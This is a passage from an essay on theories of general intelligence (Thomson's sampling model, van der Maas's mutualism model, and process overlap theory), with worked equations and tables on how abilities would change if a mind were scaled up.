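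Eysenck and Jensen also objected that tests which look unrelated can correlate more strongly than tests which look alike. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards must have a lot in common, yet Jensen noted that they correlate less than vocabulary and block design do. The overlap formula allows for this. If the two digit tests use 300 bonds each and share 150, which is well above chance, they correlate .5. Two unrelated tests that use 600 bonds each share 360 by chance alone and correlate .6. Jensen also found that reaction time in a choice task correlates more with an untimed vocabulary test than with a test of clerical checking speed, which is harder to explain. In their 2017 paper, van der Maas and colleagues doubt whether the facts behind these objections are robust.

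The objection from brain damage is more serious. If an injury destroyed all 300 of A's bonds, B would lose the 90 it shares with A and should get noticeably worse. But Jensen pointed out that real injuries can spare abilities like B. In *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, Protzko and Colom (2021) concluded that damage to one area of the cortex causes local rather than global deficits. They considered this inconsistent with the idea that tests sample shared processes, though possibly consistent with one form of the bonds model.

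Purely random draws have trouble explaining an injury that impairs only one test. If eleven tests each draw 300 of the 1,000 bonds, only about eight of test A's bonds would belong to A alone, so almost any injury that affected A would also affect other tests. Shalizi's version does better because it gives each test some abilities of its own. In one of his tests, 473 of the 702 abilities were unique to that test, and an injury confined to them would ruin it and leave the other ten intact.

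That saves the sampling explanation but weakens the hope that abilities will rise together. If an injury can destroy the parts that only one ability uses, practice may be able to improve those parts alone, which would not help the other abilities.

*Is Psychometric g a Myth?* also objects that different sets of tests should produce different general factors if the general factor is only a total of whatever processes a set happens to use. In the study with 42 tests, they didn't. The objection fails if the sets draw at random on the same pool of processes, because each set's general factor then reflects the total of that pool, so the factors should agree.

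### Is it Spearman's model again?

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, accuses Thomson of spending decades restating Spearman. Tredoux argues that because any bond can contribute to any test, the bonds are general intelligence "sliced and diced into pieces". The share of the pool that a test uses takes the place of its loading, and the expected correlation between two tests, √*p* × √*q*, is Spearman's product rule in different symbols. Thomson had said that chance alone could explain the pattern, but Tredoux replies that the expected correlations depend only on the shares, which Thomson assumed.

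This is right about the correlations, which is why the two models are so hard to tell apart. But a bond that enters three tests in ten isn't general in the way that Spearman's factor is. The models also differ in what happens when somebody trains one ability, since the benefits can spread only in Thomson's. Thomson insisted that he meant more than that g was made of parts, and he called the causes behind it "an inextricable tangle".

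Thomson was less hostile to g as a practical measure. *A conversation between Charles Spearman, Godfrey Thomson, and Edward L. Thorndike* (Deary, Lawn and Bartholomew, 2008) quotes his remark that the real defence of g "is simply that it has proved useful".

I find Tredoux more convincing when he asks how the bonds would solve a problem. Suppose genetic engineering doubled a mind's bonds from 1,000 to 2,000. If a test that used to draw on 300 of them now drew on 600, every score would rise and the correlations would stay at .3. If it still drew on 300, no score would rise, and the correlation between two such tests would fall to .15. We can't tell from the model which would happen, and that is the main thing we need to know to forecast the effects of scaling.

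Tredoux also points out that complex problems have steps that depend on one another. Having twenty times as many bonds doesn't let a mind finish a twenty-step proof in one step. Something has to divide up the work and put the results together, and a sum of bonds leaves this out. Thomson had warned that the combined effect of bonds needn't be a simple sum. Process overlap theory, a 2016 descendant of his model, still adds up processes of the same kind, but strength in one kind can't make up for weakness in another. If most difficult tasks depend on the same organising process, a sampling theory would contain something very like a common cause, because that process could limit performance on all of those tasks however many bonds a mind has, and improving it could raise performance on all of them.

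## 2006: abilities that help each other grow

In the mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, mental processes start out independent, as Thomson's bonds do. Thomson's bonds stay independent for life, but these processes become correlated as a child grows because progress in one speeds up progress in others. A child with a better short-term memory develops good strategies for a task more easily, and good strategies make better use of limited memory. On this view, unlike Thomson's, a test that measured only one process would still correlate with other tests.

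### Good lakes and bad lakes

The idea comes from ecology. Suppose biologists survey several small lakes, recording the water quality and the number and variety of plants and animals, and find that lakes which do well on one measure tend to do well on all. A psychologist might look for a single property behind this general factor of lakes, while a biologist would probably look at how the parts of a lake affect one another. For example, clear water lets light reach the plants, and plants shelter the tiny animals that eat algae, which keeps the water clear. As a result, a lake with a small advantage in one respect can end up better in many.

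The comparison with lakes is loose because real lakes contain a lot of competition. Van der Maas and colleagues concede that such lakes wouldn't show a simple positive manifold.

### The growth equation

The model uses a standard equation for interacting populations, with mental processes in place of species:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ)/*K*ᵢ

- *x*ᵢ is the current level of process *i*, and *a*ᵢ sets how fast it grows.
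- *K*ᵢ is its resource limit, the level it would reach if it grew alone.
- *M*ᵢⱼ is an entry in the interaction matrix, the table of numbers for how much each process *j* helps process *i*. A negative entry means that *j* hinders *i*.

The first part of the equation describes a process growing alone. It grows slowly at first, then faster, and stops when it reaches *K*. The second part adds the help it gets from all the other processes, in proportion to their levels. With that help, growth stops only when

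*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

If two processes would each reach 3 alone, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.5, both settle at 6, because 6 = 3 + 0.5 × 6. Each ends above its *K* of 3, so *K* is not a ceiling in this model, despite its name.

### Three simulated populations

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. They drew each person's growth rates, starting levels and resource limits at random, with the resource limits having a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. They let the processes grow until their levels stopped changing, then correlated those levels across people as if they were test scores. They did this under three sets of assumptions.

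| Scenario | Resource limits of different processes | Interactions | Correlations between abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No link | independent | none | near 0 |
| Common cause | correlated .5 | none | about .5 |
| Mutualism | independent | all 0.05 | about .5 |

In the last two scenarios, a single factor fitted the results well and every process loaded highly on it. No one could have told from the correlations alone which population had a common cause.

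People in the mutualism population differ in overall ability because some, by chance, have slightly higher resource limits on average. Mutual help between abilities magnifies this advantage. With interactions of 0.05, a person's average level ends up at four times their average resource limit, while the differences between their own abilities stay about as large as they would have been without help. The scores correlate because their common part grows while their separate parts stay about the same.

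The general factor, g, is then a weighted sum of many unrelated resource limits. One person may score well because of an exceptional memory, another because of language, and a third because they have no particular weakness. This would explain why nobody has found a single physical cause of g. Van der Maas and colleagues suggest that the best way to refute their model is to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g.

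In the mutualism model, the final levels of abilities don't depend on their starting levels or growth rates, so test scores in infancy should be poor predictors of adult ability. This fits a classic study in which scores in the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with scores at 18. The model also implies that giving a mind a head start or making it learn faster would get it to its final levels sooner but wouldn't raise them.

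### When growth stops

For all the processes together, the final levels are

**x*** = (**I** − **M**)⁻¹**K**

where **K** is the list of resource limits and **I** is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The formula adds up rounds of help. In the simulated mutualism population, an average process would reach 3 alone. Each process gets help from 15 others, so a first round of help adds 15 × 0.05 × 3, or 2.25. The others have also gained 2.25, and their extra help adds another 1.69. Every round is 0.75 times as large as the previous one, and the total approaches 12.

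The 0.75 is the largest eigenvalue of **M**. An eigenvalue is the factor by which mutual help is multiplied from one round to the next when its proportions across the processes stay the same. If no process hinders another, the processes settle at finite levels only when every eigenvalue lies inside the unit circle in the complex plane, meaning that its size is less than 1. Otherwise the rounds of help don't shrink, and their sum has no limit.

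Van der Maas and colleagues give the formula and prove the condition. The figures in the next table and the later figures for altered minds are calculations from their formula and don't appear in their paper. With 16 processes, resource limits averaging 3 and interactions of equal strength *c*, the largest eigenvalue is 15*c*.

| Strength of each interaction (*c*) | Largest eigenvalue | Final level of abilities | Correlation between abilities |
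|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0.45 | 5.5 | .14 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 12 | .51 |
| 0.06 | 0.90 | 30 | .87 |
| 0.065 | 0.975 | 120 | .99 |
| 1/15 or more | 1 or more | no finite level | – |

Raising the interaction strength by 30 percent, from 0.05 to 0.065, makes the abilities ten times higher. At a strength of 1/15 (about 0.0667) or more, the abilities grow without limit.

One of the paper's own simulations used a higher value, 0.065. The researchers wanted a general factor that forms early in childhood and then stays stable, which they considered the safest reading of mixed evidence, and this value produced one. But by the formula, it also produces adults whose abilities correlate .99, far above what psychologists find in real test scores.

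### How near the threshold are people?

In this model, stronger correlations mean that a mind is closer to unlimited growth. If 16 processes correlate .3 on average, the largest eigenvalue must be about 0.63, and mutual help has raised abilities to about 2.7 times the level they would have reached in isolation. Unlimited growth would require every interaction to become about 60 percent stronger. At .41, the average correlation that Erceg and colleagues found, the eigenvalue would be about 0.70 and abilities would be 3.3 times their isolated level.

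The estimate depends heavily on the number of processes, which nobody knows. These are the results for the same correlation of .3.

| Number of processes | Largest eigenvalue | Level compared with isolated growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.5 times |
| 16 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |
| 100 | 0.85 | 6.6 times |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 21 times |

When many processes help one another, their combined effect can be large even if each interaction is tiny. With 1,000 processes, an interaction strength of less than 0.001 is enough to produce the correlation of .3, and making it 5 percent stronger would remove the limit on growth.

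The estimate also assumes that mutual help produces the whole correlation. In the common-cause scenario, abilities correlated .5 without any mutual help, so their eigenvalue was 0. If people's resource limits correlate a little, or tests share some of the same processes, as in Thomson's model, the true eigenvalue is lower than the estimate. Van der Maas and colleagues think a full explanation may well need elements of all three accounts. The calculation also treats all interactions as equal and every test as a perfect measure of one process. Ordinary test scores therefore can't show how far people are from the model's threshold.

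### Scaling a mind whose abilities help each other

Suppose an average person has 16 processes, each with a resource limit of 3 and each helping every other with a strength of 0.05. The person's abilities have all settled at 12. Here is what happens if somebody changes that mind and lets it settle again.

| Change | Ability changed directly | Each other ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 12 |
| One resource limit raised from 3 to 6 | 15.43 | 12.57 |
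| Every resource limit raised from 3 to 6 | 24 | 24 |
| One ability pushed to 1,000 and held there | 1,000 | 177 |
| Every interaction made 30 percent stronger | 120 | 120 |

*Improving something all abilities share* could mean raising every resource limit or strengthening every interaction. Doubling all the resource limits doubles all the abilities, without making the mind's profile less even. Strengthening the interactions has a much larger effect, especially near the threshold, and brings abilities closer together relative to their size. Neither Spearman's model nor Thomson's gives as strong a reason to expect abilities to grow together.

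Improving the parts of one ability also helps the others, but not by much. Raising one ability's resource limit from 3 to 6 raises that ability by 3.43 and each of the others by 0.57, or about 5 and 0.8 standard deviations in the simulated population. The others gain only one sixth as much as the improved ability, even though they correlate .51 with it. In the simple sampling model, they would gain 51 percent as much. Abilities can therefore be strongly correlated even when improving one has a rather weak effect on the others.

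If somebody raised mathematical ability to 1,000 and held it there, every other ability would gain about a sixth as much, rising from 12 to 177, or about 240 standard deviations above the simulated average. The profile would be extremely uneven, but no ability would remain at an ordinary human level. This result depends entirely on the assumption that a process at level 1,000 boosts the others a hundred times as much as one at level 10.

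The pattern of interactions also matters. To imitate the narrower factors in real test scores, van der Maas and colleagues put the 16 processes into four groups, with interactions of 0.08 within a group and 0.02 between groups. With these values, raising one resource limit from 3 to 6 lifts each of the other abilities in its group by 0.34 and each ability outside it by 0.14. Training in algebra might then help geometry more than vocabulary.

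A trainer can't tell which ability to improve from a high loading on the general factor. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated one population in which a certain process strongly influenced all the others, and another in which the others strongly influenced it. It had the highest loading in both. Yet improving a process helps the rest of the mind only to the extent that it influences the others. They suggest that this is why training people's working memory or processing speed may fail to raise general intelligence. Similarly, fertiliser is the most likely cause of murky water in a lake, but removing most of the fish has sometimes cleared the water more effectively than reducing the fertiliser.

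*Adding new parts* can greatly raise the final level of every ability if the new processes exchange help with all the old ones. This can happen even if nobody directly improves an old process or strengthens an interaction. With interactions still at 0.05, going from 16 processes to 17 raises the final level of every ability from 12 to 15. With 18, 19 and 20 processes, the levels are 20, 30 and 60. At 21, each process gets help from 20 others, the eigenvalue is exactly 1, and there is no finite final level.

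This is perhaps the model's least secure prediction. New processes may not connect to all the old ones. Learning to recognise birdsong, for example, would probably not speed up a mind's growth in algebra. If a new process receives help but gives none, the old abilities do not rise. Each connection may also weaken as their number grows, if a mind has only a certain amount of help to distribute. If the total help reaching each process stayed the same, the eigenvalue would remain at 0.75 and all the abilities at 12.

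### When abilities hinder each other

Negative entries in **M** produce the tradeoffs that the simple sampling model lacked. Suppose two processes each have a resource limit of 3 and hinder each other, with both entries at −0.5. They settle at 2 instead of 3. If the first process's limit rises from 3 to 4, that process grows to 3.33 and the second falls from 2 to 1.33. If the first limit rises to 6, the second process falls to zero. But if both limits rise to 4, both processes grow to 2.67, so even competing abilities can grow together when the mind as a whole has more resources.

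Two such processes would correlate −.8 across people. The positive manifold can still occur with considerable competition between abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues drew the interactions at random around an average of 0.05, with increasing spread. At the widest spread, 19 percent of the interactions were negative. The average correlation stayed roughly the same and the positive manifold remained, though it took more factors to describe the scores.

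Two abilities can correlate positively across people and still trade off within one mind, as spending on houses and cars can. Suppose two of the 16 processes hinder each other with a strength of 0.15, while all the other interactions remain at 0.05. The two still correlate about .11 across people, because the other 14 processes help both. Yet increasing the resource limit of one from 3 to 6 raises that process by 3.3 and lowers the second by 0.19. If they hindered each other with a strength of only 0.05, the second process would instead rise by 0.19, because help through the other 14 would outweigh the direct harm.

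Competition can also arise when processes share limited resources such as time. *Towards a general modeling framework of resource competition in cognitive development* (2023) adds this kind of competition to the mutualism model. The model still produces a positive manifold, along with delays in development and cases in which a child loses abilities. So mutual help and competition can operate in the same mind, and the balance between them may change as the mind grows.

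### Does the help continue in a grown mind?

Injuries that destroy one ability and spare others were a serious problem for the sampling explanation. Van der Maas and colleagues reply that abilities may depend on each other while they develop but not when they are used. Short-term memory is essential for first learning a skill but may no longer matter once the skill is automatic. An adult who then loses some short-term memory can keep the skill.

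That is a reasonable answer, but it isn't in their equation, where the help never stops. If an injury removes one of the 16 processes in the example, the other 15 lose its help and fall from 12 to 10, which is about 3 standard deviations in the simulated population. To keep the other abilities from falling, we have to add the assumption that growth stops in adulthood and each ability stays at the level it has reached.

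With that addition, damage and improvement no longer spread between abilities in an adult. Raising a fully developed mind's mathematics to 1,000 would leave its other abilities at 12. The mutualism model therefore predicts the gains in the table only if the change is made while the mind is still developing, or if its development is restarted. The best evidence that abilities help each other grow comes from children. For example, Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) found in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* that vocabulary and reasoning supported each other's growth in 227 six- to eight-year-olds.

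### Would abilities really run away?

If the largest eigenvalue is above 1, the equation predicts unlimited growth in all the abilities that help one another. Van der Maas and colleagues call such growth unrealistic and advise avoiding it in simulations. Ecologists have known about the problem for decades, and one of them, Robert May, called it an "orgy of mutual benefaction". According to Rohr, Bersier and Arditi (2025), populations whose interactions are all positive can coexist, die out or explode.

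An explosion here means growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, which exponential growth never does. In *Environmental Brownian Noise Suppresses Explosions in Population Dynamics*, Mao, Marion and Renshaw give an example with two populations, each helping the other twice as strongly as it limits itself. Both start at 1 and become infinite after about 0.69 units of time. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before then. Predictions about scaling depend on where it fails and what replaces it.

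Mao and colleagues prove that random fluctuations in the strength of the interactions, however small, stop the populations from exploding to infinity in a finite time. But this offers little reassurance about a growing mind, because the fluctuations have a larger effect as the populations grow, until they cause a crash. In one of the paper's simulations, a single population stayed low most of the time, with occasional surges. If a mind worked like that, its abilities would soar and collapse at random, which doesn't resemble how people develop.

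Saturation seems a more natural limit. *Adaptive foraging of pollinators fosters gradual tipping under resource competition* models the benefit that plants and pollinators get from each other as a curve that rises steeply at first and then levels off, since a plant needs only so many visits from bees. Mental abilities probably help each other in a similar way much of the time. For example, a larger vocabulary helps a child with arithmetic word problems only until the child understands all the words.

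We can add the same curve to the mutualism model. Suppose the total help any process receives can approach but never exceed 20, a limit chosen only for illustration.

| Case | Original model | Help limited to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All interactions 0.05 | 12 | 7.3 |
| All interactions 0.1 | no finite level | 12.8 |
| Interactions 0.05, one ability held at 1,000: level of each other ability | 177 | 18.2 |

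Help can no longer raise an ability above 23, which is its resource limit of 3 plus the maximum of 20, so there is no runaway growth. Most of the benefit of one superhuman ability also disappears, because a process at level 1,000 gives hardly more help than one at level 500. The abilities still rise together at first, but then the improved one leaves the others far behind. Raising the others further would require raising their own resource limits.

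The positive manifold is no evidence against saturation, because it comes from minds within the human range, where a curve that later levels off can look almost straight. Predicting unlimited joint growth means extending the straight part of the curve beyond that range.

Runaway growth could also be limited to a few abilities. Quanta Magazine's *How Nature Defies Math in Keeping Ecosystems Stable* (2018) describes simulations in which two species that depend on each other do so well that all the others can die out. Similarly, a few abilities might strengthen one another while competing with the rest for time or memory. In such a mind, mathematics and programming might grow rapidly together while other abilities declined.

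### Skills as a network

In 2019 van der Maas and other researchers in Amsterdam proposed another network model, called wired intelligence. Its units are individual skills and facts, such as knowing that 7 + 7 = 14, each of which a person has either learned or not. Some units are connected, and a person has learned either both units in a connected pair or neither. In the basic version, the correlation between two skills across people equals the chance that some chain of connections joins them. Since that chance can't be negative, the model produces a positive manifold without a common cause. It also gives skills in the same domain a higher chance of being connected, so they correlate more strongly.

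The model predicts that as a network gains skills, more of them join one large cluster and the correlations rise. In networks with more than about 100 skills, simulated people began to divide into those who had learned nearly everything and those who had learned almost nothing, with few in between. A slight bias towards learning, which represents education and a suitable environment, made success more likely in larger clusters. The researchers acknowledged that the split might be too sharp, because the model includes nothing that corrects mistakes, as good teaching would.

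This is a kind of joint growth, since a whole cluster of skills can become available at once. But in the model, a person can't get better at a skill they have already learned, so a mind can be more capable only by having more skills. A new skill benefits from the old ones only if it connects to them, and the model assigns those connections by chance.

*Evolving networks of human intelligence* describes both mutualism and wired intelligence as stationary theories and calls adding mechanisms of growth a serious challenge. Mutualism consists of a growth equation, but its resource limits, interactions and number of processes are all fixed before growth begins, and together they determine where growth ends. Scaling a mind changes at least one of these, and the equation doesn't predict how a change in one would affect the other two.

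## 2016: shared attention processes as a bottleneck

In Spearman's model and in the simple version of Thomson's, a test score is a sum, so a large enough strength can make up for any weakness. In 2016 the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed process overlap theory, which is based on Thomson's bonds model but in which strengths can't always make up for weaknesses. According to the theory, solving a test question requires both mental processes specific to a domain, such as words or shapes, and processes that control attention, for example by keeping the goal in mind or shutting out distractions. Tests in every domain draw on these attention processes, though no single process is involved in every question. *Attention control and process overlap theory* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of somebody with strong verbal skills who struggles on a reading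 test because they can't keep their attention on a long passage.

The theory grew out of research on working memory. In a test of short-term memory, people only have to remember things, such as a string of digits. In a test of working memory, they also have to do another task in between, such as judging whether a pattern is symmetrical. Burgoyne and colleagues describe a 1999 study in which working memory predicted reasoning after the researchers controlled for short-term memory, but short-term memory no longer predicted reasoning after they controlled for working memory. This suggests that reasoning depends more on controlling attention than on storing information.

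### A product instead of a sum

Conway and colleagues write the theory as an equation. For a question that needs attention and one specific domain, it is

*P*(correct answer) = *P*(attention step) × *P*(specific step)

In the simplest version, each step follows the same S-shaped curve:

*P*(step) = 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

Here *θ* is the combined strength of the processes a person uses for that step, and *b* is how much the question demands of them. When *θ* equals *b*, the chance of passing the step is 0.5. Strengths add up within a step, so one good spatial process can make up for a poor one. But the chances of passing the two steps multiply, so good attention can't make up for poor spatial processes.

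Suppose a woman has a 0.5 chance of passing the attention step of a vocabulary question and a 0.9 chance of passing the specific step. Her chance of answering correctly is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If her attention improves until her chance of passing the attention step is 0.99, her chance of answering correctly nearly doubles, to 0.89. Perfect attention would raise it only to 0.9, and to go higher she would have to improve her vocabulary.

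At the start, a small gain in attention helps her five times as much as an equal gain in verbal strength. After her attention has improved, another small gain in it helps only a tenth as much.

To check that this rule can produce a general factor, Conway and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 200 independent processes each. They assigned 50 processes to attention and 50 each to verbal, spatial and abstract reasoning problems. A typical verbal or spatial question used 6 attention processes and 14 specific ones, while a typical reasoning question used 14 attention processes and 6 specific ones. A standard model with a general factor fitted the nine simulated tests well, and reasoning had the highest loading on that factor. Three tests of different attention processes together accounted for 48 percent of the variance in the general factor, so the factor didn't correspond to any one of them.

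### Raising the shared limit

The same equation can forecast how scaling a mind changes its abilities. Suppose a mind has an attention level of 30 and specific levels of 50 for verbal problems, 80 for spatial problems and 200 for mathematics, and that harder problems demand equally more of attention and of the specific processes. For each kind of problem, the difficulty at which the mind has an even chance of success is then roughly the lower of its attention level and its specific level. The table shows that difficulty, to within one point, as attention rises and nothing else changes.

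| Attention level | Verbal problems | Spatial problems | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| 200 | 50 | 80 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 200 |

As attention improves, the abilities all rise together at first. They then diverge, because verbal ability stops rising at an attention level of 50, spatial ability at 80 and mathematics at about 200, after which better attention improves none of them. In Spearman's model, by contrast, raising the general factor by 10 has the same effect however high it already is.

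*Improving the parts of one ability* may not improve performance at all in this model. If attention is at 30, raising the mind's specific verbal level from 50 to 500 leaves its verbal performance at 30. If attention is at 1,000, the same increase raises verbal performance to 500 and doesn't affect the other abilities. *Adding new parts* for a new domain gives the mind another ability under the same attention limit. The old abilities improve only if attention is limiting them and the new parts strengthen attention.

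The levels in the table are invented, but the order of events isn't. Abilities grow together while the shared processes are the main limit on performance, and diverge afterwards. If ordinary adults already have enough attention for most problems, the period of joint growth is largely over for them.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

The theory also predicts that abilities will correlate less among more able people. If poor attention holds somebody back on every test, their scores should all be low for the same reason. People with good attention should fail for different reasons, one because of a small vocabulary and another because of weak spatial skills.

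Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Spearman proposed it in 1927 after finding weaker correlations among typically developing children than among children with special educational needs. In Tucker-Drob and Salthouse's (2008) summary of the reasoning, general resources are scarce at low levels of ability but plentiful at high levels, where the quality of specific structures becomes the limit.

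Two large reviews support Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies published over a century and found that correlations and loadings fell as ability rose. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) covers 51 methodologically sound studies with 264,300 participants. Most of the results supported the law in both children and adults, with effects large enough to matter in practice. Breit, Brunner and colleagues (2025), in *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*, analysed German results on the Wechsler tests from 4,129 people. They found the effect at all ages, and it was particularly large in young adults.

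*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* illustrates the size of this effect with data from 10,535 Irish schoolchildren, whom researchers divided into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test. Across seven other tests, the first principal component accounted for 43.6 percent of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2 percent among the high scorers. These percentages correspond to average correlations of about .34 and .26, so the high scorers still had a clear positive manifold.

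Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey (2025), in *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, used data from 17,979 American children, tested up to seven times between kindergarten and fifth grade. They allowed the relation between general ability and each test score to curve. Of 34 estimates, 26 showed diminishing returns, two showed the opposite and six showed no significant curve. For fifth-grade mathematics, the slope is about 1.08 at one standard deviation below average general ability and about 0.60 at one standard deviation above.

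*Cognitive dedifferentiation in later life* followed Scots born in 1936 as their abilities declined. Over five rounds of testing, the general factor's share of the variance in four broad abilities rose from 60 to 66 percent. A shared limit that tightens with age would produce this rise, but the four abilities' loadings on the general factor did not increase significantly overall. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that test scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the positive manifold weakened.

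### How tests can create or hide the effect

An effect of this size could come from the tests. If a test has many easy questions and few hard ones, able people score close together near the top, which lowers the correlations among their scores even if their underlying abilities are as closely linked as other people's. Too many hard questions can likewise lower the correlations among less able people and hide a real effect. The choice of people also matters, because correlations are usually weaker in a group with a narrow range of ability than in a group with a wide one.

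Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, tested whether a modern statistical method could separate these possibilities. They used results from 11,335 military school recruits and three simulated data sets. The first simulation contained a real law of diminishing returns. The other two had no real effect, but one had too many easy questions and the other had an uneven selection of people. The method couldn't clearly distinguish the real effect from the false ones. They also point out that only slightly more than half the studies in the 2017 meta-analysis directly confirmed the law.

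Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, dealt with lopsided distributions by transforming the scores of British twins aged 7, 9 and 10 to fit a bell curve. The first principal component still accounted for more variance in the less able group at every age, but the difference was mostly not significant after age 7.

Sorjonen and Melin (2020) showed by simulation in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* that illness, low motivation or confusion about the language of a test can also strengthen the correlations among low scorers. A feverish child, for example, does worse on every test.

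The law is probably real, because it often appears in large samples, but the effect is small and hard to measure. It is only indirect evidence for process overlap theory, because any shared limit that matters less at high ability could produce it.

### Does weak attention really block everything?

The product rule predicts that specific skills should be worth more to people with good attention. If better vocabulary raises the chance of passing the specific step from 0.5 to 0.9, the overall chance of success rises by 0.20 for somebody with a 0.5 chance of passing the attention step, and by about 0.40 for somebody with a 0.99 chance.

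Bardach and colleagues mostly found the opposite. In 23 of 34 estimates, specific skill mattered more for children with lower general ability, as if it partly made up for that lower ability. Only six, in early mathematics and working memory, showed the reverse. General ability isn't the same as attention, so this doesn't refute the product rule, but it counts against a strict version. A child who knows the multiplication table by heart may need less attention to do a sum.

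Conway and colleagues reanalysed three data sets, with 243, 234 and 945 people, to look for the attention processes themselves. In their simulation, each of three attention tests contributed separately to the general factor, but in the real data only one did. They attributed much of this difference to problems with how the original studies measured attention.

*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) analysed 12 attention tasks and four reasoning tests taken by 237 young adults. To isolate attention, the study compared easy and hard versions of the same task, such as naming the ink colour of a neutral word and of a word for a different colour. The attention processes that could be measured reliably were unrelated to one another, as process-overlap theory predicts. But they correlated with reasoning at only about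 0 to .22, while general processing speed correlated with it at up to .36. The reasoning tests had time limits, which may have exaggerated the importance of speed.

Such comparisons are difficult because subtracting one score from another removes much of what a test measures well. If scores on the easy and hard versions each have a reliability of .90 and correlate at .80, the difference between them has a reliability of only .50. Low correlations with reasoning may therefore reflect poor measurement as well as a weak relationship.

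### One attention ability or several

Randall Engle's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology has a rival account, the executive attention framework. It treats attention control as a broad ability to stay focused on what matters and resist distraction. This ability supports both maintaining useful information and disengaging from information that is no longer useful. Someone reading in a park, for instance, has to keep the story in mind and stop thinking about a conversation they just overheard.

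Burgoyne and colleagues, who belong to this group, tested the idea with 399 adults aged 18 to 35. They used tasks scored for accuracy and tasks whose difficulty adjusted to each person's performance, rather than subtracting scores. Attention control loaded .98 on the general factor, while working memory, reasoning and sound discrimination loaded .72 to .81. Allowing for attention control reduced the correlation between working memory and reasoning from .70 to .37, and that between reasoning and sound discrimination from .58 to about zero.

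The loading of .98 is weaker evidence for a single cause than it looks, because the study included no tests of vocabulary or general knowledge and used only the four best-performing of ten attention tasks. Controlling for attention also changed the correlation between working memory and sound discrimination from .38 to −.48, which is hard to explain.

Burgoyne and colleagues agree with Kovacs and Conway that attention matters across many tasks. The two groups disagree about whether g represents a psychological ability or only summarises several independent processes. Burgoyne and colleagues argue that even on Kovacs and Conway's account, shared attention processes cause the correlations, so it would be reasonable to treat g as a cause.

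In *Getting Spearman off the Skyhook*, a commentary published alongside the theory in 2016, Deary, Cox and Ritchie doubt that the theory is new. They compare it to an older theory by the psychologist Mike Anderson, in which all thinking runs on one basic mechanism, much as all cassettes play on one machine, and even a good tape can't be heard if the player is damaged. They also argue that attention tests may merely redescribe g, that the theory is hard to test, and that the law of diminishing returns is minor if it exists at all. They think an explanation of g needs to start from mechanisms in the brain.

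The cassette player is both a bottleneck and a single common cause. Replacing a damaged player improves the sound of every tape, but after that the quality of the recordings sets the limit. The same would be true if the player's quality depended on ten independent parts. Forecasts of whether abilities will grow together therefore depend less on whether g is one thing or several than on whether shared and specific processes add or multiply.

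### Carrying the trend beyond human ability

The Irish figures can't be extrapolated very far. The averages of the upper and lower halves of a bell curve are 1.6 standard deviations apart. A straight line through the correlations of .34 in the lower half and .26 in the upper half would reach zero at a verbal reasoning score equivalent to an IQ of about 183. Beyond that, the correlations would become negative, which a shared bottleneck gives no reason to expect. A curve that falls by a constant proportion fits the two halves equally well but never reaches zero.

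The curve for fifth-grade mathematics breaks down sooner. For a child with average specific skill, it peaks when general ability is about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, and at 10 standard deviations it predicts mathematics performance 3.6 standard deviations below average. The curve clearly can't be used to predict the abilities of a superhuman mind, though it may describe ordinary schoolchildren well.

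Even a reliable trend would only compare different people. The bottleneck equation is more useful for scaling because it describes how a single mind answers a question, but it doesn't specify how much attention harder problems need. Suppose a mind has a 0.99 chance of keeping its place at each step of an argument and never fails for any other reason. It will get through 100 steps only 37 percent of the time. Raising the chance per step to 0.999 increases that to 90 percent, in any domain with arguments of that length.

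An attention limit that hardly matters on an IQ test could therefore hold back every ability on longer problems. Removing it could start another period in which abilities improve together, until specific processes became the limit again.

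## What happened when human abilities were raised

Correlations alone can't distinguish the explanations, as Thomson showed with dice. *Measuring mental capacity* also calls the bonds and g models statistically indistinguishable. Van der Maas and colleagues note that when every ability helps every other equally, their mutualism model implies the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings.

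Some versions of mutualism are easier to recognise. If abilities form a circle and each strengthens only its neighbours, then neighbours correlate more strongly than abilities on opposite sides, and no factor model is equivalent. But nobody knows which abilities actually strengthen which, so a supporter of mutualism can usually choose a pattern that fits a given table of correlations.

The explanations disagree more about what happens when abilities change. These are the predictions of the simplest version of each.

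| What happens | Common cause | Sampling | Mutualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the abilities share improves | gains follow the loadings | gains follow the loadings | all abilities gain |
| Only one ability improves | the others stay the same | the others gain in line with their correlation with it | the others gain a little, while the mind is still developing |
| A child is unusually good at one ability for their general level | no extra growth in the others | no extra growth in the others | faster growth in the others |

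### Rising scores across generations

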